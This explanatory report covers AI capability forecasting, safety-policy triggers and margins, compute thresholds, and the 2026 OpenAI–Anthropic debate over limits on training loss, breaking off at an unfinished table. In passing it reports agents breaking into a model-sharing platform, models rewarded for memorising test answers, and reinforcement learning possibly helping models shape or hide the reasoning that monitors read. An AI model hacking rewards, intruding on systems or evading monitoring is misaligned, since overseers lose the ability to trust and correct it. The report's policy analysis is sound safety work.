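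Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose 288 changes to machine learning programs on eight competition problems. Half the changes were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted each new score from the existing code, the idea and the edited lines, before seeing any result. After 19 exclusions, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variation in outcomes, where choosing at random would explain none. It correctly predicted whether the score would improve or worsen 82% of the time. The weakest, Kimi K3, explained 13% of the variation and got the direction right 69% of the time. Results varied greatly between problems. The share of variation Claude Opus 5.5 explained ranged from 94% on one problem to 39% on another.

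Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When the real change was 2 units, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. This is less of a fault than it seems, because a forecaster with incomplete information should make cautious predictions, and these will fall short of the biggest outcomes even if they are right on average. By the paper's figures, when Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 unit, the real change was about 0.8, so its predictions were if anything slightly too large. The same effect applies to human forecasts of AI progress, since sensible forecasts will look too low if they are judged only on the advances that turned out to be largest.

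Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, asked 11 language models to predict the rest of a training run given its first fifth, settings, description and code. The test covered 682 real runs. The score, called skill, is 0 for a forecaster that repeats the last measured value and 1 for a perfect one. The best language model and the best curve-fitting method scored as follows.

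| Runs | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs by outside users, with sparse records | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Loss was again easier to forecast, and a language model with access to the code barely beat a curve fitter given only the numbers. The models' knowledge helped more when the early curve was uninformative. In one experiment, a change to the code took effect only after the first fifth of training. Given a description of the change, two models correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs, while picking the run with the lower loss so far was right 46% of the time. Showing a model three related past runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%.

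Failures were much harder to predict. Shortly before a run broke down, with 2% of the budget still to go, the best models rated the failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73% of the time; guessing would give 50%. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, no general method caught half of the failures. They also tried to predict the progress of AI agents doing research. Given the first 5% to 20% of a single agent's run, no method did better than assuming that the agent's best score so far would never improve.

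## When safeguards must be ready: triggers and margins in safety policies

Companies can rarely forecast the month in which a dangerous ability will appear, but they still have to decide when to start building protections against it. Safety policies therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards, and triggers, such as a test result or an amount of compute, at which the company must act. Some policies also include a margin, so that the trigger is met before a model reaches the threshold.

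### Anthropic's margin and its removal

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first policy of its kind from any company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The policy's first version measured progress in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra compute. If a developer triples its compute and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

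Anthropic committed to testing its models whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch gains from post-training. The tests were supposed to include a 6× buffer, so that a cleared model would need at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

In October 2024, Anthropic removed the buffer's size from its policy, about a year after introducing it. The company admitted that its tests in one domain did not explicitly aim to establish the buffer, and that it had used "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the removal to testing methods that were still too immature for anyone to say with confidence how large the buffer should be. The October 2024 revision also allowed six months of post-training gains between tests instead of three, because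 the shorter interval had led teams to run tests often rather than improve them.

After that, Anthropic had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, in the words of the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. If a model turned out to need safeguards that were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still in force in early December. It has four thresholds:

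- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon.
- A model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely heavily on AI systems that have enough access and autonomy to make catastrophic sabotage plausible.
- Models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

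None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy has a numerical margin. Anthropic also separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the recommendations. It argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead and a model past the fourth threshold. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra reports for models that pose significantly greater risks. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

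A forecast can trigger the fourth threshold, because Anthropic counts it as crossed if the company can "observe or expect" the doubling. Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest progress over at least three model generations in which AI contributed little to the research. It says this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and that earlier or more measurable thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible, but it has not set any.

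### How much time a margin buys

A margin works only if ability rises less between two tests than the margin allows. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at an effective compute of T, and a model triggers an alarm if it tests at T/6 or above. In the worst case, a model is just below T/6 at one test. If the developer tests again after effective compute has grown fourfold, the model is at about two-thirds of T, and the next test triggers the alarm before the ability appears. If the developer waits for eightfold growth, the model is at about 1.33T, and the ability has already appeared.

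Anthropic's original numbers met this condition but could leave very little time to build anything. The table uses two growth rates, 9× and 81× a year, which Anthropic gives to illustrate normal and doubled progress.

| Growth in effective compute | Time from alarm to threshold, best case | Time from alarm to threshold, worst case | Margin that guarantees nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9× a year | 9.8 months | 2.2 months | 21× |
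| 81× a year | 4.9 months | 1.1 months | 108× |

In the best case, a test happens just as the model reaches T/6. A safeguard that takes nine months would be ready in time only at the slower rate, and only if the test happened at or soon after that point.

A larger margin gives more time but requires a longer extrapolation. To set an alarm at T/21, testers must know what a model can do with a twenty-first of the compute at which it becomes dangerous, and their test must be able to detect that ability. A test like Word in Context would probably give no warning at a margin of eight, since GPT-3 still scored at chance on it with about an eighth of PaLM's compute.

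Developers try to get around this by testing parts of a dangerous task. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, describes "bottleneck" tests of skills that experts think stand between a novice and serious harm, such as following laboratory protocols. It also suggests measuring perplexity on scientific text during training, which can give a useful signal earlier than ordinary benchmarks. The strongest evidence comes from studies in which people attempt much of a simulated attack plan with and without the model, but these studies take longer than automated tests.

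Intervals set in months have a similar weakness. When METR's time horizon doubled every seven months, it grew 1.8-fold in six months. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it grows 3.2-fold in the same time, so a six-month interval that seemed adequate in 2024 now has to cover nearly twice as large a change.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, and it needs safeguards during development as well. A safety team can therefore keep working on safeguards for a High model through training and testing, but it has to finish those for a Critical model before anyone can test the completed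 model. The framework's first version, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework keeps the idea of a margin most clearly. It defines "critical capability levels" and sets an "alert threshold" on early-warning tests to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and Google DeepMind said it would test more often and speed up its safeguards. The alert worked as intended, but the company still had to guess how long it had before a model reached the critical level.

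The EU goes further and asks developers for dates. Companies can sign its voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), developers who sign must divide serious risks into tiers and describe the safeguards each tier needs. They must also estimate when they expect to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached, and explain the estimate's assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and forecasts made with other companies. When developers judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a "safety margin" that allows for improvements after the tests.

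This duty requires developers to write down forecasts that others can later score, but a forecast can meet it and still be useless for planning. A company could submit a well-justified range of nearly eight years, as wide as the one in Pimpale and colleagues' RE-Bench forecast, and its safety team would still not know when to start preparing safeguards.

### Acting when tests cannot settle the question

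In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger "ASL-3" protections, which include filters for weapons-related requests and tighter security for the model's parameters. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the biology threshold, though it had not established that it had. Teams were already building these protections the previous October, when Anthropic described its plans for them. Anthropic had therefore worked on safeguards for at least seven months before it had a model that might need them. Without that work, taking the cautious option would have meant delaying the release.

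A similar problem came up in February 2026 with AI research. At the time, the policy required a written case on the risks of misaligned models once a model could fully automate entry-level research work. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to do for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. That trigger is more practical because it is much easier to determine whether one model is better than another than whether a model can replace a junior researcher.

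Outside assessors have run into the same difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic asked it to redact had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, summarises METR's finding as Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This is a different measure from the doubling in Anthropic's policy, which since July has specified that progress must be much faster than it used to be. Progress could be much faster than it would have been without AI and still not meet that condition, since other things may be slowing it down.

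In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for new biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a step change in advance. Suppose, for example, that a weapons project has five necessary steps, and a model can get a team through four of them 90% of the time and the fifth only 1% of the time. The chance of completing the project is then 0.7%. If the next model raises the fifth step to 90%, that chance rises to 59%. Testing each step separately would show that only one obstacle was left, but not when a model would overcome it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists sudden change with scale among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned models.

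### Compute as a threshold

Governments have mostly used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's safety chapter applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using a threshold of training compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, which can do more harm. Compute is also easy to measure, and developers know it before training begins, when they cannot yet test the model's abilities. Heim and Koessler recommend using other measures alongside the threshold and updating it regularly. They do not think compute should determine which safeguards a model needs.

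Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too loose and changes too fast for fixed compute limits. Better data, post-training and more computation when the model is used can all make it more capable without a larger pretraining run, and small models regularly outperform much larger ones. Hooker would replace fixed limits with ones that change as the field does, and combine compute with other measures of risk.

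Evidence from December 2026 supports much of Hooker's argument. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, the figure includes post-training, and many of the models used "considerably less". A commenter replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

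In the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs would miss some capable models. He said that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a model-sharing platform, outside the scope of regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than others.

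Lowering the limit creates a different problem because it covers many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from similar projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the limit over time. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need only about 10²⁵ in two years. Regulators would then have to keep lowering the limit to catch models at a fixed level of danger, even though examining only the leading models requires raising it. Applying the lower limit only to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would spare small companies some of the burden but would miss a dangerous model from one of them.

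### Working back from an uncertain date

Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build, and a company expects a model to cross the threshold in 18 months. If the forecast follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months, starting in nine months gives only an even chance of being ready. For a 90% chance, the company has to finish 1.28 standard deviations before the expected date:

latest start = 18 − 1.28 × 6 − 9 ≈ 1.3 months from now

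With a standard deviation of three months, the latest start is about 5.2 months from now.

| Start of work | Safeguard ready | Chance of being in time (standard deviation of 6 months) | Chance of being in time (standard deviation of 3 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 9 | 93% | 99.9% |
| Month 1.3 | Month 10.3 | 90% | 99% |
| Month 5.2 | Month 14.2 | 74% | 90% |
| Month 9 | Month 18 | 50% | 50% |
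| Month 12 | Month 21 | 31% | 16% |

Halving the forecast's uncertainty lets the company wait almost four months longer to start work on safeguards. With the wider forecast, the company cannot have a 95% chance of finishing them in time, even if it starts today.

The wider forecast is probably more realistic. The error in METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 by itself spread the date for a one-month time horizon over about 13 months, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about three months. Uncertainty about the growth rate and about which horizon makes a model dangerous adds to that spread. The expected date may also be too late, because most forecasters have expected AI progress to be slower than it was. If the true average is 14 months instead of 18, starting in month 1.3 gives a 73% chance instead of 90%.

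The time needed to build safeguards is also uncertain. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as everyone in its public bug bounty programme combined. It had "moderate confidence" that it would finish by January 2027, more than ten months later. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished in October, after seven and a half months. Other projects will overrun. If the nine-month building time in the example has a standard deviation of three months, the latest start that gives a 90% chance of being ready in time moves from month 1.3 to month 0.4.

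### The cost of being early

A company that starts in month 1.3 will have its safeguard ready almost eight months before the expected date. Its engineers could have worked on something else, and a defence designed around today's models may need rebuilding for the models that eventually cross the threshold. If the safeguard is a filter for biology questions and the company also switches it on early, it will hinder some legitimate scientists. Anthropic exempts trusted users from its filters partly for this reason.

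How early to start depends on how these costs compare with the cost of being late. If every month early costs E and every month late costs L, the total expected cost is lowest when

chance of being ready in time = L / (E + L)

A 90% target therefore makes sense if being a month late with the safeguard is nine times as bad as being a month early. For a safeguard against a pandemic weapon, the ratio could be far higher, which would justify starting immediately even if the forecast is vague.

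If safeguards are late, the company can hold the model back rather than release it unprotected. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The Straits Times reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that no incident had prompted it. In the example, reaching the threshold six weeks later would raise the chance of being ready from 50% to 60%. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling such a delay "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Delaying a model therefore puts a company at a competitive disadvantage that starting work on safeguards earlier could avoid, and it does nothing about a competitor's model with the same ability.

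### Schedules, measurements and forecasts

Safeguards can be put on a fixed schedule, which doesn't require forecasting capabilities. Anthropic does this with its risk reports, the target dates in its safety roadmap, and its new rule of waiting 14 days before it uses a frontier model to help build the next one. Staff know what is due and when, and nobody can use a disputed test result to argue that the work is unnecessary. But competition affects which dates people choose. Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. A schedule can also be too slow if progress speeds up, as it did in 2024.

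Measured triggers let companies avoid paying for safeguards they may never need, and let outsiders check whether a company acted when it said it would. They work well when capabilities rise steadily and the safeguard is quick to build. When a safeguard takes nine months to build, the trigger has to come so early that setting it requires forecasting capabilities. Some proposals would limit training loss, which is much easier to predict but less closely tied to danger.

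Of the three, only forecasts let a company start preparing safeguards before any test shows a problem, and start sooner when the trend accelerates. In its 2024 review, Anthropic said it could manage with rough predictions while capabilities improved fairly smoothly, but that "in the future, quantitative predictions may become necessary". The argument against relying on forecasts is their record, and even with a good forecast, a company that plans around the median date will be late half the time.

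A company can use forecasts to decide when to build a safeguard and measurements to decide when to switch it on. It sets the start date by the early end of the forecast, and users have to put up with a filter only once tests can no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Opus 4. The approach suits filters, which a company can easily keep in reserve, but not protection against theft. A thief can copy a model's parameters before anyone has finished testing the model, so that protection has to be working by the time training produces something worth stealing.

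## Limits on training loss: the OpenAI and Anthropic proposals of late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that loss is a useful measure, but that a limit based on it alone would miss much of what makes recent models capable.

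### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models (models before post-training) since GPT-3.5, knowing that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed sample of its own source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report, gives the main values and the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The third column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

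| Base model | Loss | Average probability of the correct token | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
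| Expected later | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that benchmarks for particular tasks go out of date quickly because models soon reach the top score, while loss has remained the same measure for years and has been a reliable sign of new abilities. He finds mathematics the most striking case. According to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese report, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions appeared one after another in a Slack thread. Pachocki thinks AI research could see a similar burst of results as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

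The mathematics results fit the pattern that Lourie, Hu and Cho called a breakthrough, in which scores stay flat and then climb steeply. The loss curve would have given a forecaster little help in predicting them. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after OpenAI had seen both, and he says that the abilities that appear at a loss of 0.70 may be ones nobody is testing for today. The models that solved the problems had also gone through post-training, so the lower loss may not fully explain their success.

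### The proposed limits

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) quotes Pachocki's call for "common limits", which would draw on loss "and other measurements". Developers would stay above each limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, then move on to the next limit. His example of a milestone, reported by KIberblick, is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read an AI's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

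A limit on training loss has an advantage over capability thresholds because a company can forecast the loss before training starts, and shrink or postpone the run if necessary. It can test for a dangerous ability only once it has a model, and by then someone could steal it. Suppose the limit is 0.70 nats and the forecast is off by 1%, or 0.007 nats. At the pace of 2026, that error equals about 16 days of progress, whereas the error bars on METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned about 13 months.

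A limit on loss also accounts for better pretraining methods, which a limit on compute does not. One METR staff member, speaking personally and quoted by Mowshowitz, would rather limit loss than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Pachocki names four difficulties himself:

- Each company measures loss on its own data, so the numbers are hard to compare.
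- Loss does not indicate which tasks a model can do.
- Post-training can greatly improve a model without lowering its loss.
- Nobody knows how low loss can go, and close to the floor small improvements could correspond to large gains in ability.

### Why loss began to fall faster

In an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found loss falling about seven times as fast as before and dated the change to February 2026. They fitted two connected straight lines to 13 models and left out OpenAI's unreleased model, so the steeper line depends on about nine months of releases from a single company.

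Even so, the difference matters for planning. Going from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 would take roughly three years at the old pace and five or six months at the new one. A safety team that needed nine months to build a safeguard would have plenty of time at the old pace but too little at the new one.

More compute is one possible explanation for the faster fall in loss, but OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and Raschka says he would still love to see it plotted against compute. If the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling law held for OpenAI's code, then from a starting loss of 0.90, the old pace would correspond to effective compute growing roughly 1.6-fold a year, and the new pace to roughly 45-fold. The ninefold growth that Anthropic uses to illustrate normal progress lies between them. This would make sense if OpenAI's released models had fallen behind what it could train, and then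 caught up.

There is some evidence that the flat part of the curve partly reflects which models OpenAI chose to sell. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a larger model, in February 2025. Its loss was about 0.876, lower than that of o3, which came out two months later. GPT-5.2's loss was back near GPT-4's at the end of the year. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5.

AI may also have helped improve the methods. Huxiu reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, up from 23% in March. One researcher credited discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a key insight in the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. Help from AI would explain the latest models better than the start of the acceleration, because models released in February must have finished pretraining when the agents were weaker.

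The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the change is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary. Larger vocabularies tend to have longer tokens, so without a correction the switch would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later speed-up look bigger.

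Another criticism is that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a test made of code without improving them as much elsewhere. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the loss of open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and found that the three losses were strongly correlated. This weakens the criticism, although OpenAI's models may differ.

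Under any of these explanations, OpenAI may still have forecast each model's loss to within 1% from smaller runs with the same recipe. But extending the 2022–2025 line from February to November 2026 would have given a forecast about 0.10 nats too high, an error of 13% on a loss of 0.76. A company can therefore know well in advance whether its next run will cross a limit, while people outside it may be unable to predict when the industry will reach that limit.

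### Equal loss and unequal ability

Anthropic had been more secretive about its progress. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research there, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. On 30 November Mowshowitz called on the company to publish its training losses, or at least explain what was wrong with the measure, and complained that Anthropic had not named a concrete alternative.

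Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), it runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, on the company's capability index. Both companies' losses fall over time, but each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable.

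Kaplan shares Pachocki's aim, which he describes as avoiding "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI systems that build ever more capable successors with nobody in control. He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The table gives his comparisons as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. The scores are from Anthropic's own index.

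| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 |

"Nearly equal" applies to the three Claude models among themselves, since Anthropic's losses are not on OpenAI's scale.

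GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.3, like the steeper of the two invented benchmarks in the explanation of capability indices, GPT-4o would score 2% and o3 would score 94%. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable.

This is consistent with the finding that pretrained models with equal loss on the same training text have similar abilities, because the models in Kaplan's comparison also differ in how they were developed after pretraining.

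### How post-training adds ability

According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets the model apply it. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader marks them, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely.

Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and a base model gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes the solution 8% of the time, which gives the grader some successes to reward. If further training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model completes the solution 61% of the time. It may also learn to write longer reasoning and check its own work. OpenAI's published loss doesn't change, because OpenAI measured it on the base model.

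Measuring the finished model's loss instead would not solve the problem. Reinforcement learning rewards correct solutions rather than accurate predictions of code written by OpenAI's programmers, so a model could become a much better programmer while getting slightly worse at predicting that code.

Post-training still depends on pretraining to some extent. If the base model never solves a problem, the grader has no successes to reward, so a limit on loss might eventually slow the gains from post-training too, though it is unclear how soon. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

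### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov made a rough estimate of the effect by fitting a straight-line formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The formula predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models, whatever their loss, improved by 13.3 points a year.

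If the same holds for the leading closed models, a limit on loss could slow progress by about half at most. A ten-point gain would then take 17 months instead of nine. The extra eight months would be very valuable to a team that needs nine months to build a safeguard, but the limit would not stop models that comply with it from gaining dangerous abilities.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers, especially once a limit makes post-training the only way to improve models. Companies would then move researchers and computing power into post-training, and the 6.9 points a year might rise to nine or ten. But post-training might also run out of easy gains without better base models to work on. The data come from a period when companies were free to improve both base models and post-training, so they cannot show which effect would be larger.

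One of Kaplan's objections is the move towards reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that he considers it more likely than pretraining to make models depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A flawed environment might, for example, check a program with five known inputs, so that training rewards a model for cheating by memorising the five answers.

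A related problem with the milestone is that a loss limit could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could make monitoring harder while everyone waits for it to improve. OpenAI research described by 虎嗅网 suggests that reinforcement learning may make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which is the text that monitors read. But the same research found that as loss falls, models get better at complex reasoning without writing the steps down. That also weakens monitoring, which is a good argument for limiting loss.

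Larsen and colleagues accept that a limit on loss would be incomplete and therefore worse than a broader one. They argue that it would still be no worse than having no limit, unless it crowded out better measures. They think any working standard is probably worth that risk, because companies could later extend it to post-training. Pachocki's wording already allows for other measurements, so Kaplan's objection applies mainly to a limit based on loss alone.

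### Gaming the number

A company could also raise a model's loss so that the model looks less capable than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan also argues that companies could get round a limit very easily.

An auditor would notice a missing letter, but smaller tricks can also matter. Suppose a developer takes a tenth of the probability from each of the model's predictions and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary. The model still ranks the tokens in the same order, but the loss on an ordinary token rises by about 0.105 nats, the negative logarithm of 0.9. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would have a reported loss of about 0.80. The difference equals eight months of progress at the recent pace,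 and the developer could undo the change with simple arithmetic.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that technical auditors read the training code and data and, if necessary, train the model briefly to bring out abilities that the company has hidden. They expect auditors to catch the worst cases. The harder cases are changes with a plausible purpose, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, training it to fill in gaps instead of predicting the next token, or using an unusual tokenizer. A company might make any of these changes for good technical reasons, but they would change what its loss measures.

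### Comparing companies and choosing a level

Different test texts seem the easiest of Pachocki's four difficulties to fix. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make a shared test for all the leading companies without much trouble. Ivanov's losses are already independent of the tokenizer. Dividing the total penalty by the text's length in characters instead of tokens can achieve this. Mowshowitz thinks comparisons between companies can wait, because what matters at first is how loss changes within each company's family of models.

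A shared test would not make the comparison entirely fair. Lourie and colleagues found, using models trained on C4 and RedPajama, that changing the test text can reverse which training set looks better. If the test were made of code, a company that trained less on code would reach the limit later than a rival whose models were no more capable overall. Using a mixture of texts would reduce this problem, and keeping the mixture secret would stop companies from tuning their training data to it.

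Nobody has a good way to choose the limit. In the invented example below, loss falls towards a floor, and the excess above it shrinks with Chinchilla's published exponent of 0.154.

| Assumed floor | Share of the excess removed by going from 0.76 to 0.70 | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 17% | about 3 times |
| 0.60 | 38% | about 21 times |

The two developers would report the same improvement, even though one had made a much larger advance. Evenly spaced limits of 0.76, 0.70 and 0.64 could therefore correspond to very uneven steps in ability.

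Larsen and colleagues think the unknown floor and the weak link between loss and task performance affect only the decision of when to apply a limit. This does not worry them much, because they think alignment, security and society's preparation are all inadequate, so companies should slow down now. Their argument resolves the difficulty only for people who agree about the urgency. A company that wants to continue until a specific danger is near will still ask why the limit is 0.70 and not 0.65.

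### Progress that builds up behind the limit

Larsen and colleagues' biggest concern is what they call overhang. A simple version of the limit would forbid new models with a lower loss for a few months, but researchers could keep discovering better training methods during that time. If someone stole or leaked those methods, other developers could use them immediately. If the companies lifted the limit or one of them broke it, progress could jump back close to the old trend.

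Suppose companies stop at a loss of 0.76 for six months while their methods keep improving at the recent pace. When the limit ends, the next model could go straight to about 0.68, the far end of the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities. The pause would give safety teams six more months, but the next step would be larger, and they would have had no models in between to test.

Larsen and colleagues still think the trade would be worthwhile. Overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Companies could also relax the limit in stages. In the example, they might stop at losses of 0.74 and 0.72 to test each model. Almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. For example, if companies move computing power from capability research to safety, they can move it back later, and if they delay releases,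 stronger models accumulate inside the company.

They would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well as the training runs. This would reduce the build-up, but inspectors would have to judge what thousands of researchers and AI agents are working on, which is much harder to check than a loss. Overall, they think Pachocki's limit would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow AI development. Mowshowitz also finds loss highly useful, even though it leaves out at least half of what matters.

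### What a combined measure would contain

Kaplan proposes tracking loss alongside how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, overlaps with this proposal and covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures.

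The components differ in how early a safety team could have them.

| Component | What it would catch | When a company could know it |
|---|---|---|
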